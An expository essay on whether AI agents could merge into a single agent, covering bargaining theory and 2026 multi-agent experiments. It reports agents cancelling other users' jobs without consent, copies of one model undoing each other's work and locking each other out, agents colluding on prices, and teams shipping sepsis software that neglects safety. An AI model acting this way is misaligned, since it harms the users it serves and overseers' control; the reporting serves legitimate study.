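A developer might therefore be able to make thousands of instances treat themselves as one agent by adding a sentence to their instructions. But another sentence could reverse this, so their unity would be much easier to undo than that of a body or an ant colony.

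### Conditions met, unmet and unknown

The eight conditions drawn from biology give different results for copies on one job and for agents that serve different users.

| Condition | Copies of one model with one assignment | Agents that serve different users |
|---|---|---|
| Joining pays | Met for some large tasks, though one agent often does better than a team | Unknown, since users may gain more by replacing their agents with one |
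| Benefits return to those who cooperate, or to their copies | Met if each copy wants the shared result | Unmet unless the users agree to share the gains |
| Members gain nothing by favouring themselves | Met if the only goal is the shared result, unmet if each copy values its own score | Unmet whenever the users' interests conflict |
| Outsiders can't get in | Met while the operator keeps the system secure | Unmet when agents deal with strangers |
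| The group can suppress the conflict that remains | Partly met, but developers hold the power, not the group | Unknown, and depends on whether agents can inspect each other |
| Whole groups compete and leave similar successors | Mostly unmet, because developers choose what to copy | Unmet |
| Specialisation pays and closes the exit | Unmet so far, because the best models are generalists | Unmet, because each agent can work alone |
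| Signals connect the members, who have reason to trust them | Met for text and shared files, unknown for direct sharing of internal states | Unknown, because agents can exchange messages but may have reason to deceive |

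## Whether agents with different goals would choose to merge

While copies of one model with the same goals have nothing to negotiate before they merge, agents with different goals must first agree on the merged agent's goals, and each will join only if it expects to do better than it would alone. Economists and AI researchers have worked out in some detail what such an agent would look like, but their work doesn't show that agents would agree to form one.

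### What a merged agent would want

Most of this work assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, called its utility. For each possible action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. The numbers reflect how the agent chooses between gambles. Suppose a whole cake is worth 30 to Alice and no cake is worth 0. If she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-thirds chance of a whole one, half a cake is worth 20 to her.

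John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent acts as if it is maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, and no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fourth condition is independence, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains this way: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better.

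The economist John Harsanyi extended this to groups in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the conditions of his theorem. Every member must obey the axioms of expected utility, and so must the group. If every member finds one option at least as good as another, the group must agree, and if one of those members finds it strictly better, so must the group. A group that meets these conditions has to maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

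U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows geometrically where the weights come from. Each plan the merged agent could follow is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The agent can also choose between two plans at random, so every point on the line between them is available, and the points fill a shape with no dents. A plan is efficient if no other plan would make one member better off without making the other worse off. Efficient plans lie on the outer edge of the shape, where a straight line can touch it without cutting through. The slope of that line gives the weights on the two utilities for which no available plan has a higher weighted sum than the efficient plan.

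*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that a merged agent can make a choice that is bad for every member, depending on the rule it follows. Suppose cutting a cake nearly ruins it, so each of two members values half the cake at 10 and the whole cake at 30. An agent that always protects whoever ends up worst off will cut the cake. Both members would rather toss a coin for the whole cake, which has an expected value of 15 for each.

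Greaves reports that critics have questioned whether a group should obey the axioms at all. If Alice and Bob both need the only available kidney, an equally weighted sum of their utilities rates giving it to Alice outright as highly as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but the independence axiom rules out that preference. Greaves mainly discusses another dispute, over whether these utilities measure well-being. Agents deciding whether to merge can ignore that dispute, because each only has to prefer the deal.

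### A hundred cakes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks a weighted sum of utilities is the wrong model for agents that merge. In his example, Alice and Bob each get the same utility from every extra cake they receive. If the merged agent gives one member's utility more weight, that member gets all the cakes. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets them, so the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one member.

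This problem comes from the members' preferences more than from the weighted sum. Suppose instead that each member's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, so that the first cake is worth more than the fiftieth. If Alice gets x of 100 cakes and Bob gets the rest, the sum with equal weights is √x + √(100 − x). This is highest at x = 50, where giving Alice one more cake would add about as much to her utility as it would take from Bob's.

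| Alice's cakes | Bob's cakes | Sum if every cake is worth 1 | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 100 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 14.1 |

Unequal weights then produce unequal shares without leaving anyone empty-handed. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets 80 cakes and he gets 20.

One reply to Ngo points out that even agents who value every cake equally may be happy with an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose two agents share a budget that can buy 120 cakes for whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply, or 100 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the budget evenly, each gets 55 cakes on average. If they spend it all on the cheaper one, each gets 60 on average.

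Ngo accepts this reasoning but thinks such a deal would fail in practice. Each member has a reason to lie about how much it costs to supply them, and any member who learns they will get nothing has a reason to leave. Outsiders could also interfere. For example, an ally of Alice could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her.

Lying is a problem for other ways of combining agents too. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an agent as a probability distribution that favours the outcomes it wants to bring about. It combines agents by taking a weighted average of the logarithms of their probabilities and converting the result back into a distribution. The merged agent is therefore the same kind of object as its members, as Kulveit wants from a theory of agency. Suppose Alice gives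 three outcomes 70%, 25% and 5%, and Bob gives them 5%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the merged agent gives them 30%, 40% and 30%, so it most favours the compromise that neither ranked first. But if Alice exaggerates and reports 90%, 9% and 1%, her favourite rises from 30% to 48%.

### Rules instead of a shared goal

Ngo concludes that agents should bargain over how to make decisions, and choose a procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by being honest and following the rules. One example is "I cut, you choose", in which the person cutting a cake has a reason to make the pieces equal because the other person picks first. Members might also take charge of different kinds of decisions, or delegate to one member. A procedure can also handle situations nobody foresaw, whereas a bargain over outcomes would have to cover each one in advance.

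He calls the result coalitional agency and sketches a more ambitious version with three parts:

- A prediction market forms the coalition's beliefs. Members buy and sell claims about the future, so those who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it.
- An auction chooses its plans. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward, which discourages them from overstating what the plan is worth.
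- A vote settles its values. One member's vote, picked at random, decides the matter, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Ngo expects the random vote to encourage compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob have half the votes each. Each has a favourite option worth 10 to them and nothing to the other, while a compromise is worth 7 to both. If they vote for their favourites, each expects 5, and if both vote for the compromise, each gets 7. But if Bob votes for the compromise and Alice votes for her favourite, she expects 8.5 and he expects only 3.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the vote produces the compromise only if the two can make a binding promise, or if they face each other in votes often enough to punish cheating. Ngo also acknowledges that members could start with extreme demands to win concessions.

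If the scheme worked, the market's prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs, and the result of the vote would serve as its goals. This would come closer to blended agency than a weighted sum does, because members would keep their own goals and share control of the coalition. Ngo calls the idea vague and tentative, and nobody has shown that bargaining agents would arrive at it.

### Whether a coalition would stay one

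Several of Ngo's critics think a successful merger would produce an ordinary utility maximiser. They argue that two AIs would not settle for an inefficient deal, because by definition another deal would be better for at least one of them and no worse for the other. Efficient deals lie on the edge of the shape in Critch and Russell's argument, where the merged agent maximises a weighted sum. The weights determine what the agent does where the edge is curved, but where it is flat, as with Alice and Bob's cakes, the members can toss a coin to decide which of two maximisers to create.

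Ngo replies that it may be most efficient to put one member in charge and have it take the other's wishes into account, but that few agents would trust another with so much power. Democracies accept slow and inconsistent decisions for the same reason.

Another critic thinks coalitions are unstable and could collapse into rule by one member, perhaps one chosen at random. How much members would lose on average depends on their preferences. If Alice and Bob value every cake equally, tossing a coin for all 100 gives each an average of 50, the same as sharing them. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, the coin toss is worth 5 to each and an even split about 7.1, so both have a reason to keep sharing. This supports Ngo's reply that picking a leader at random is usually very inefficient, but it doesn't rule out a member seizing control, which would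 be worth 10 to whoever succeeded.

The same critic points out that the members of a tight coalition tend to become parts of a machine with a single purpose, as the polyps of a man-of-war have done. An observer could then predict the whole without thinking about its members' interests. A coalition might therefore be only a step toward a complete merger. But unlike Alice and Bob, the polyps are genetically identical and don't have to bargain.

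### Betting on who is right

Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. When they don't, the members of a merged agent can gain by betting against each other. Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

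No fixed weights can produce this result. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's share of the weight is under a third, gives Alice the whole cake if her share is over two-thirds, and cuts the cake in half if her share is in between. The colour doesn't affect the robot's choice, because neither Alice nor Bob cares about it.

Andrew Critch had already found the general rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). The merged agent should multiply each member's weight by the probability that this member gave to what the agent then observed. Suppose two members start with equal weights, and Alice gives an event a probability of 0.8 while Bob gives it 0.2. If the event happens, their weights become

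0.5 × 0.8 : 0.5 × 0.2 = 4 : 1

If it doesn't happen, they become 1 to 4. If Alice is right about three such events in a row, she will have 64 times as much weight as Bob.

The calculation resembles how a rational observer updates beliefs, but it also changes how much each member's wishes count. Both members should want this arrangement at the start. With square-root utilities and 100 cakes, weights of 4 to 1 give Alice 94 cakes and Bob 6. Each member expects to get the 94, so each values the deal at about 8.2, compared with 7.1 for an even split.

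Critch hopes such deals will make shared ownership attractive enough for rival countries to build one powerful AI together instead of racing each other. Ngo thinks the result supports his idea that bargaining agents would end up with something like a prediction market. The rule applies only to members who already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may do better to trade some of her influence for his information than to bet against him.

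The bet that makes the merger attractive at the start also makes it harder to sustain. Once the event has happened, the loser has only a fifth of the influence and would do better to renegotiate. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts can help only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled.

### Deals that would help everyone but fail

These results describe the best merger two agents could make, not whether they would make it. Critch notes that a merged agent can count as efficient even if it serves one member and ignores the other. Whether the agents would merge depends more on what each could get alone. Suppose Alice could make 70 cakes alone and Bob could make 10, while together they could make 100. If each agent's utility is the square root of the number of cakes it gets, equal weights would give Alice only 50 cakes, so she would refuse, even though merging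 produces 20 extra. Both gain only if her weight is between about 1.5 and 3 times his, and they still have to agree on a figure in that range.

Two agents will find it harder to agree to merge if neither knows what the other could get alone. Suppose they would produce 100 by merging. Each knows how much it could get alone, but knows only that the other's amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If one could get 60 and the other 20, merging would add 20, but the first would reject an even split, which would give it only 50. If they agree to give more to whichever agent claims it could get more alone, both have a reason to exaggerate.

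In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a buyer and a seller with private information face the same problem. If neither can be sure that a sale is worthwhile, both are free to walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal, then no rules can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. Applied to the merger above, their results imply that even under the best rules, the agents would merge only when merging adds at least 25. About 44% of worthwhile mergers would fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the agents would lose only about 16% of the total gain.

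The proof assumes that both sides are perfectly rational, so intelligence alone doesn't remove this barrier. A more intelligent agent may be better at spotting lies, but the other agent may also be better at lying. The size of the gain from merging matters more. If both agents know that neither could get more than 50 alone, they can always agree on an even split.

Promises that nobody can enforce are another barrier. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever go to war, given that both could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing on the likely result. Part of his answer is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff about it. Another part is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

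Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 in the fighting whatever the outcome, so each expects 40 from war. A lasting even split would be better for both. But if one of them will be strong enough next year to win 80% of the time, it could then expect 70 from war and would leave the other no more than 30. The declining state therefore does better to attack now. The rising state would gladly promise to keep the even split, but nothing would hold it to that promise later.

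A partial merger can create the same problem, since a member that hands over its computers, money or secrets is left weaker if the deal breaks down. A complete merger partly avoids it, because neither original agent remains to break the agreement, but both would still need to trust the process that replaces them.

### Reading each other's code

Unlike states, software agents might be able to prove what they will do. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that read each other's code, as CliqueBot and FairBot do. A pair of programs is in "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies, are in such an equilibrium. With the payoffs from Proto and colleagues' experiment, each player gets 48. If one player switched to another program,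 the other's CliqueBot would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 25.

This makes promises enforceable, but it doesn't determine which promises the players will make. Tennenholtz showed that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. If the two states could negotiate through such programs before either grew stronger, any split that gave each at least 40 could be stable. War could also be stable. If each state wrote its program to fight unless it got 60, they would fight, and neither would gain by giving in.

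The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, is working on a partial remedy called safe Pareto improvements. These reduce the damage from conflict without changing either side's bargaining power or requiring them to agree on what is fair. For example, the two states could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate the war and divide the prize according to the result. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war but would expect 50 instead of 40. The group warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, might lock in commitments that rule out such agreements.

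Inspection could also reduce the problem of private information. If agents can prove how well they would do alone, those who would do best will prove it to get better terms. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the weakest have no reason to. But an agent's code doesn't show everything that matters, such as whether it has hidden allies or spare computers elsewhere. The other side also has to know that the code it is reading is the code that will run.

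One proposal deals with that last difficulty by having both agents supervise the construction of their replacement. Each checks that the new agent runs the agreed program, then hands over its resources and shuts down. Ngo objects that this works only if the program states its goals explicitly, whereas a neural network's goals are hard to read. He adds that agents could game the process by changing themselves first. For example, an agent that falsely claims to become furious when it gets no cake could rewrite itself so that the claim is true, and then prove it. The agents could instead base the deal on records of how each was trained, but then they would have to trust the records.

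Agents with simple, readable goals would therefore merge most easily. Ngo compares them to companies that exist to make money for shareholders, which can combine through a takeover, and to the two countries that a royal marriage helped to unite as Spain by reducing their interests to those of their rulers. Other agents could then face pressure to simplify their goals so that they can join a winning coalition. Ngo is fairly optimistic that they could resist this pressure, because few agents want their goals simplified and they could cooperate to limit such competition.

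Even if agents could inspect each other perfectly, they wouldn't necessarily merge, because inspection would also make contracts between separate agents more reliable. Merging has an advantage mainly when the future is too unpredictable for a contract to cover, but that is also when agents would find it hardest to judge what they would be giving up.

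## What teams of AI agents do in experiments and in use

People gave every member of the largest AI teams of 2026 the same goal, so the members had nothing to negotiate. These teams proved several famous theorems, but experiments in which a team has two conflicting goals, or each member has a different goal, are better evidence about whether agents merge.

### Teams with one assignment

The thousand instances that proved Fermat's Last Theorem wrote a third as many output tokens (the small chunks of text a model produces) as the earlier team of dozens, and their proof was a seventh as long. Martin and colleagues also used a newer model and let it build on lemmas from the earlier run, so the two runs differed in more than team size. The larger team's clearest advantage was speed. If all its members worked for the full 28.7 hours, a single agent would have needed more than three years to do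 as much work.

People did not direct either team closely. According to Anthropic's technical report, people in the earlier run occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked them for each other and proved them. They kept track of the project on Prove2Me, a platform that shows how each statement breaks down into smaller ones and which of those are ready to prove. Their plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, as Anthropic notes, so they did not have to devise their own approach. The later team had no such platform, but it got more help with the mathematics because it started with a list of 59 intermediate statements.

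People were more involved at the company Axiom Math. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians spent 24 days directing dozens of agents. Together they produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 31 human contributors and show the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. When the work exposed a problem in the published argument for one theorem, the group found another way to prove it. Finding another way to the same goal is a sign of agency, as when ants get round an obstacle, but here the group included people as well as AI agents.

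On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set a much larger team of 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later. Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, adds that people still debate how far the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to its starting point.

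In each case, people chose the theorem the agents worked on. Formal proof also makes cooperation unusually easy. Lean checks every step, so an agent can build on another's result without trusting it.

### Freedom to choose where to look

A team of agents has more room to develop its own aims when people leave more of the task unspecified. For its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new.

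*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, compares this team with agents that searched independently. With Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using about 6.5 million output tokens (roughly 310,000 per flaw), while the team found 266 using about 27 million (roughly 100,000 per flaw). But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories that the researchers had assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

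The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the team was not simply doing the same work faster. People had decided what the team was searching for, but its members chose where to look and gradually developed tools and specialities. Specialisation also helped cells form bodies, but these agents could still work alone.

Coordination was harder when parts of a task depended on each other. Adding agents did not necessarily make such work more efficient. Groups could avoid conflict by dividing the work so completely that they hardly collaborated. They also struggled when each member had only part of the information needed for a decision. Even the best groups chose the right option only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Greater scepticism made agents suppress correct objections, and greater openness made them easier to manipulate.

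Agents can also collaborate without being assigned to a team. In June 2026, researchers at Together AI and Stanford published a paper about anonymous agents that shared ideas on an open forum. According to *How a Crowd of Anonymous AI Agents Broke a 40-Year Math Record* (2026), a podcast with an AI-written script, a single agent called KawaiiCorgi took the most decisive step. If that account is right, the forum helped an agent solve a problem, but we can explain the result without assuming that the forum itself had a goal.

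### One agent or many

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

| Task | Change from a single agent's score |
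|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% with a lead agent |
| Web browsing | +9.2% when agents communicated as peers |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70%, depending on the kind of team |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 70% would reduce a score of 50% to 15%. Agents can research different parts of a financial question separately. In the planning game, later steps depend on earlier ones, and agents lose information when they have to summarise what they know in messages.

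A fixed token budget adds to the problem. Suppose a task allows 100,000 tokens and each agent needs 8,000 to read the instructions for its tools. A single agent has 92,000 left for the task. Five agents use 40,000 on the instructions and have 60,000 left between them, before they send any messages.

Teams also differed in how well they caught mistakes. By the researchers' measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams in which a lead agent checked results before combining them.

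Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, so on any given task, stronger models should gain less from working in teams. The 45% figure comes from particular benchmarks and is not a universal limit. The statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results, although it picked the best kind of team for 87% of the configurations held back to test it. Teams may also still help stronger models because people give those models harder tasks, on which a single agent may be too slow or unreliable.

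Later evidence is mixed. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xu and others in which a single agent often matched a team of identical agents. According to 冷眸, however, Anthropic expects agents that specialise and coordinate to overtake agents that search independently as models improve.

The best team size depends on the task too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination used a growing share of the token budget. This finding is about token use, not the quality of the applications. A thousand agents could still be useful for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof divides into many pieces that agents can work on separately.

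### Leaving safety to someone else

A team can act on different priorities than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of eight programmers and a project manager, all running the same model.

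The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody unnecessarily, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings, and teams favoured savings more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points,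 while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So how safely a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will behave, and more capable models do not reliably have smaller gaps.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves things for someone else to deal with. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix this once they had discovered it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

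An AI model labelled the behaviours from transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each label, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased the labelling.

Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. A similar remedy worked for consulting proposals, where teams running Claude Opus 4.1 had produced less ethical advice than a single agent.

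The team seems to have neglected its members' concern for safety rather than acquired a new goal. Its software might suggest that it preferred savings, even though each member working alone would have put more weight on safety. The regulators who approved a drug that none of them wanted to approve are a similar case. But a team that really preferred savings should defend that preference, for example by overruling the safety lead or finding another way to cut costs. Instead, clear responsibility and a written specification largely restored the behaviour of a single agent.

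### Separate agents for separate users

Members of those teams at least had the same instructions about what the software should achieve. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, each agent served a different user. Groups did worse than a single agent that served everyone, and the details of the experiments help explain why.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they could not. Agents also participated less in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of 4, compared with 10% in teams of 16.

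GPT and Qwen agents advanced their own users' interests by cancelling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually had better group results. A group can therefore become more productive because some members override others, even without agreeing on a common goal.

Elsewhere, agents often acted before reading their messages. When they arranged food orders and trips, one user's request had almost always been sent to the agent that made the final booking, but that agent had seen it in time only 47–67% of the time. It honoured 56–68% of the requests it had seen and 19–36% of those it had not.

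Direct messages could even make agents less successful. At a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Both groups could read shared patient notes, so the agents without direct messages could still exchange information.

Models that did better alone did not consistently lose less when they worked in teams. When information about the clinic's patients arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol fell from 93% as a single agent to 57% as a team, while Opus 5 fell from 85% to 70% and Sonnet 5 from 60% to 45%.

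These problems were easier to fix than the first results suggest. With better instructions or clear priorities, separate Opus 5 agents could outperform one agent that served everyone.

| Task | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking urgent clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |
| Adding code to a project before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |

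The comparison favours the teams because the single-agent scores come from runs without the extra instructions. In the clinic task, the extra instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. In the coding task, agents learned which changes mattered most, and a lead told them which one to drop.

A lead agent also helped with the shared computing budget. It had no jobs of its own and had instructions to create as much value as possible. When the researchers also told it to rank jobs by value, groups with four or eight users beat the single agent, even when the lead could only give advice.

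These results weaken the case for replacing separate agents with one, because users can keep their own agents and still get good group results. A group that follows a lead's ranking of everyone's jobs is also closer to being an agent itself than a group in which each member looks after one user. But the researchers supplied the lead and its goal, so the agents did not bargain for a common goal in the way Ngo expects members of a coalition to do.

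### Copies that fight and copies that collude

Copies of one model do not necessarily unite when their instructions conflict. In another part of Anthropic's August study, three agents running the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could be in use at a time, and the agents started without information about each other.

新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the agents assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They first undid each other's work, then locked each other out of the system. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, in which agents removed their hostile software, apologised in writing and asked people to intervene.

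The truces show that agents with incompatible assignments can stop fighting, but not that they will merge. The agents returned the decision to people instead of giving it to a joint agent. They may have trusted each other more easily because they were copies of the same model, but a model trained to avoid harm and defer to people might behave the same way with agents that aren't copies of it.

Copies can also cooperate in ways their users' customers would not welcome. In 冷眸's account of Anthropic's market experiment, agents colluded on prices by responding to public signals, without communicating directly. Each seller's desire for more profit is enough to explain this simple convention, without assuming that the group has a goal of its own.

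Similarity among agents also caused congestion, because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice at the same time. They add less to a group than the same number of independent agents would, as do people whose errors are correlated.

### Voices inside one model

A single model can also appear to contain a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues studied the reasoning that models write before they answer a question in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026). They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including some built on the same base models. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for signs of conversation in the text.

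After accounting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include questions and answers, 21 points more likely to change viewpoint, and 19 points more likely to reconcile different views. These conversational patterns were more common on harder problems. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a challenge to its own assumption about a molecule, while DeepSeek-V3's contained no corrections and led to the wrong answer.

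The researchers also tested whether conversation causes better reasoning or only accompanies it. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity associated with expressing surprise in conversation. Changing the strength of that pattern could make the model more accurate.

In a separate experiment, researchers trained small models on number puzzles and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. The models still began to question themselves and change viewpoint. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training.

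These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can help a model reason, but not that the voices are agents. Someone who mutters "wait, that can't be right" is usually checking their own work, not consulting someone else. The surprise pattern may help for a similar reason, since Kim, Lai and colleagues found that part of its effect came through other reasoning strategies. They define a society of thought as text that simulates an exchange between perspectives. They leave open whether the model simulates the conversation directly or simulates minds that have it. By contrast, Kim, Gu and colleagues count a model that reflects on its own output as one agent, because a single process makes all the decisions.

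The voices also share a memory, and training rewards them together for the final answer. A better sign of separate agency would be a voice that kept pursuing its own goal even when this made the answer worse. The experiments did not test for that, so they don't show that the model contains separate agents, let alone that such agents have merged.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the study, see debate inside models as support for their view that intelligence is social. But such debate also gives developers a reason to build fewer teams. If one model can produce several useful perspectives by itself, the benefit of keeping minds separate, which Millidge calls the internalization gap, may be smaller than it appears. A simulated debate is less useful when all the voices share a mistaken belief, or when the work is too large for one agent to finish in time.

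## Whether humans and AI could become one unit

AI systems might also merge with people. The biologist Paul Rainey, whose laboratory bred mats of bacteria to study how groups become individuals, argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and their AI devices could go through a transition in individuality. He called such transitions "imminently realizable". He developed the idea with the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) and then alone in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. The last is more cautious. It sets out how to recognise a transition but does not predict that one will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

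### What would have to reproduce

Rainey's criterion is that the pairing itself must evolve. Pairs of a person and an AI would have to differ from each other, produce new pairs, and pass on the traits that made them succeed or fail. Dependence isn't enough, since someone may be unable to find the way home without a phone, but the two don't produce another person with a similar phone. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes the same point about societies, which may not reproduce even when their members can no longer live apart.

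Pairs that can't yet reproduce as a unit can't evolve that ability by natural selection on pairs. Rainey proposes that something outside the pairs can make them reproduce as units at first, as the spacing of reeds in a pond does for mats of cells. He calls this a scaffold, and his 2023 paper includes an experiment with one.

The researchers put equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which differed only in a fluorescent protein, into each of 60 wells. An equal mix glows yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and started two new communities from each, using about 100 cells for each new one. Chance would often upset the balance, since 100 cells from an equal mix typically contain about five too many of one colour. Yet the communities were still yellow after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose 30 communities at random, the green cells, which grow faster, took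 over.

A scaffold can therefore hold unlike partners together even when this goes against the short-term advantage of one of them. But the researchers did all the sorting and copying, and the experiment does not show that the bacteria came to need each other. Rainey expects that longer selection would favour cells that keep the balance themselves. This happens in computer models, where the balance lasts after the scaffold is gone.

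### Three routes

Rainey describes three ways in which AI could become part of such a unit.

| Route | How the AI continues | Does the pairing reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Developers update a lasting system that many people use | No |
| Self-copying AI | AI lineages reproduce and form partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners stay together across generations |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass their AI systems on to their children | Yes |

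Rainey and Hochberg mainly had in mind shared infrastructure, a system "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" that advises people throughout society, learns from them and changes how they live. Such a system could affect human evolution. If everyone used the same AI to find jobs and partners, people who worked well with it might have more children. But because their neighbours would have the same AI, natural selection would still act on differences between people, not between person-AI pairings. Dairy farming similarly favoured adults who could digest milk, but it didn't turn farmers and cows into one organism. By Rainey's later analysis, the system would not form a new individual with its users unless the pairing also began to reproduce.

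Self-copying AI could meet the criterion, but humans and AI might have conflicting interests. Rainey expects that they would need sanctions or a choice of partners to keep cooperating, as bean plants and their root bacteria do. AI would also have to start reproducing in its own right. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that the current methods that paper describes are a form of domestication, since people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy.

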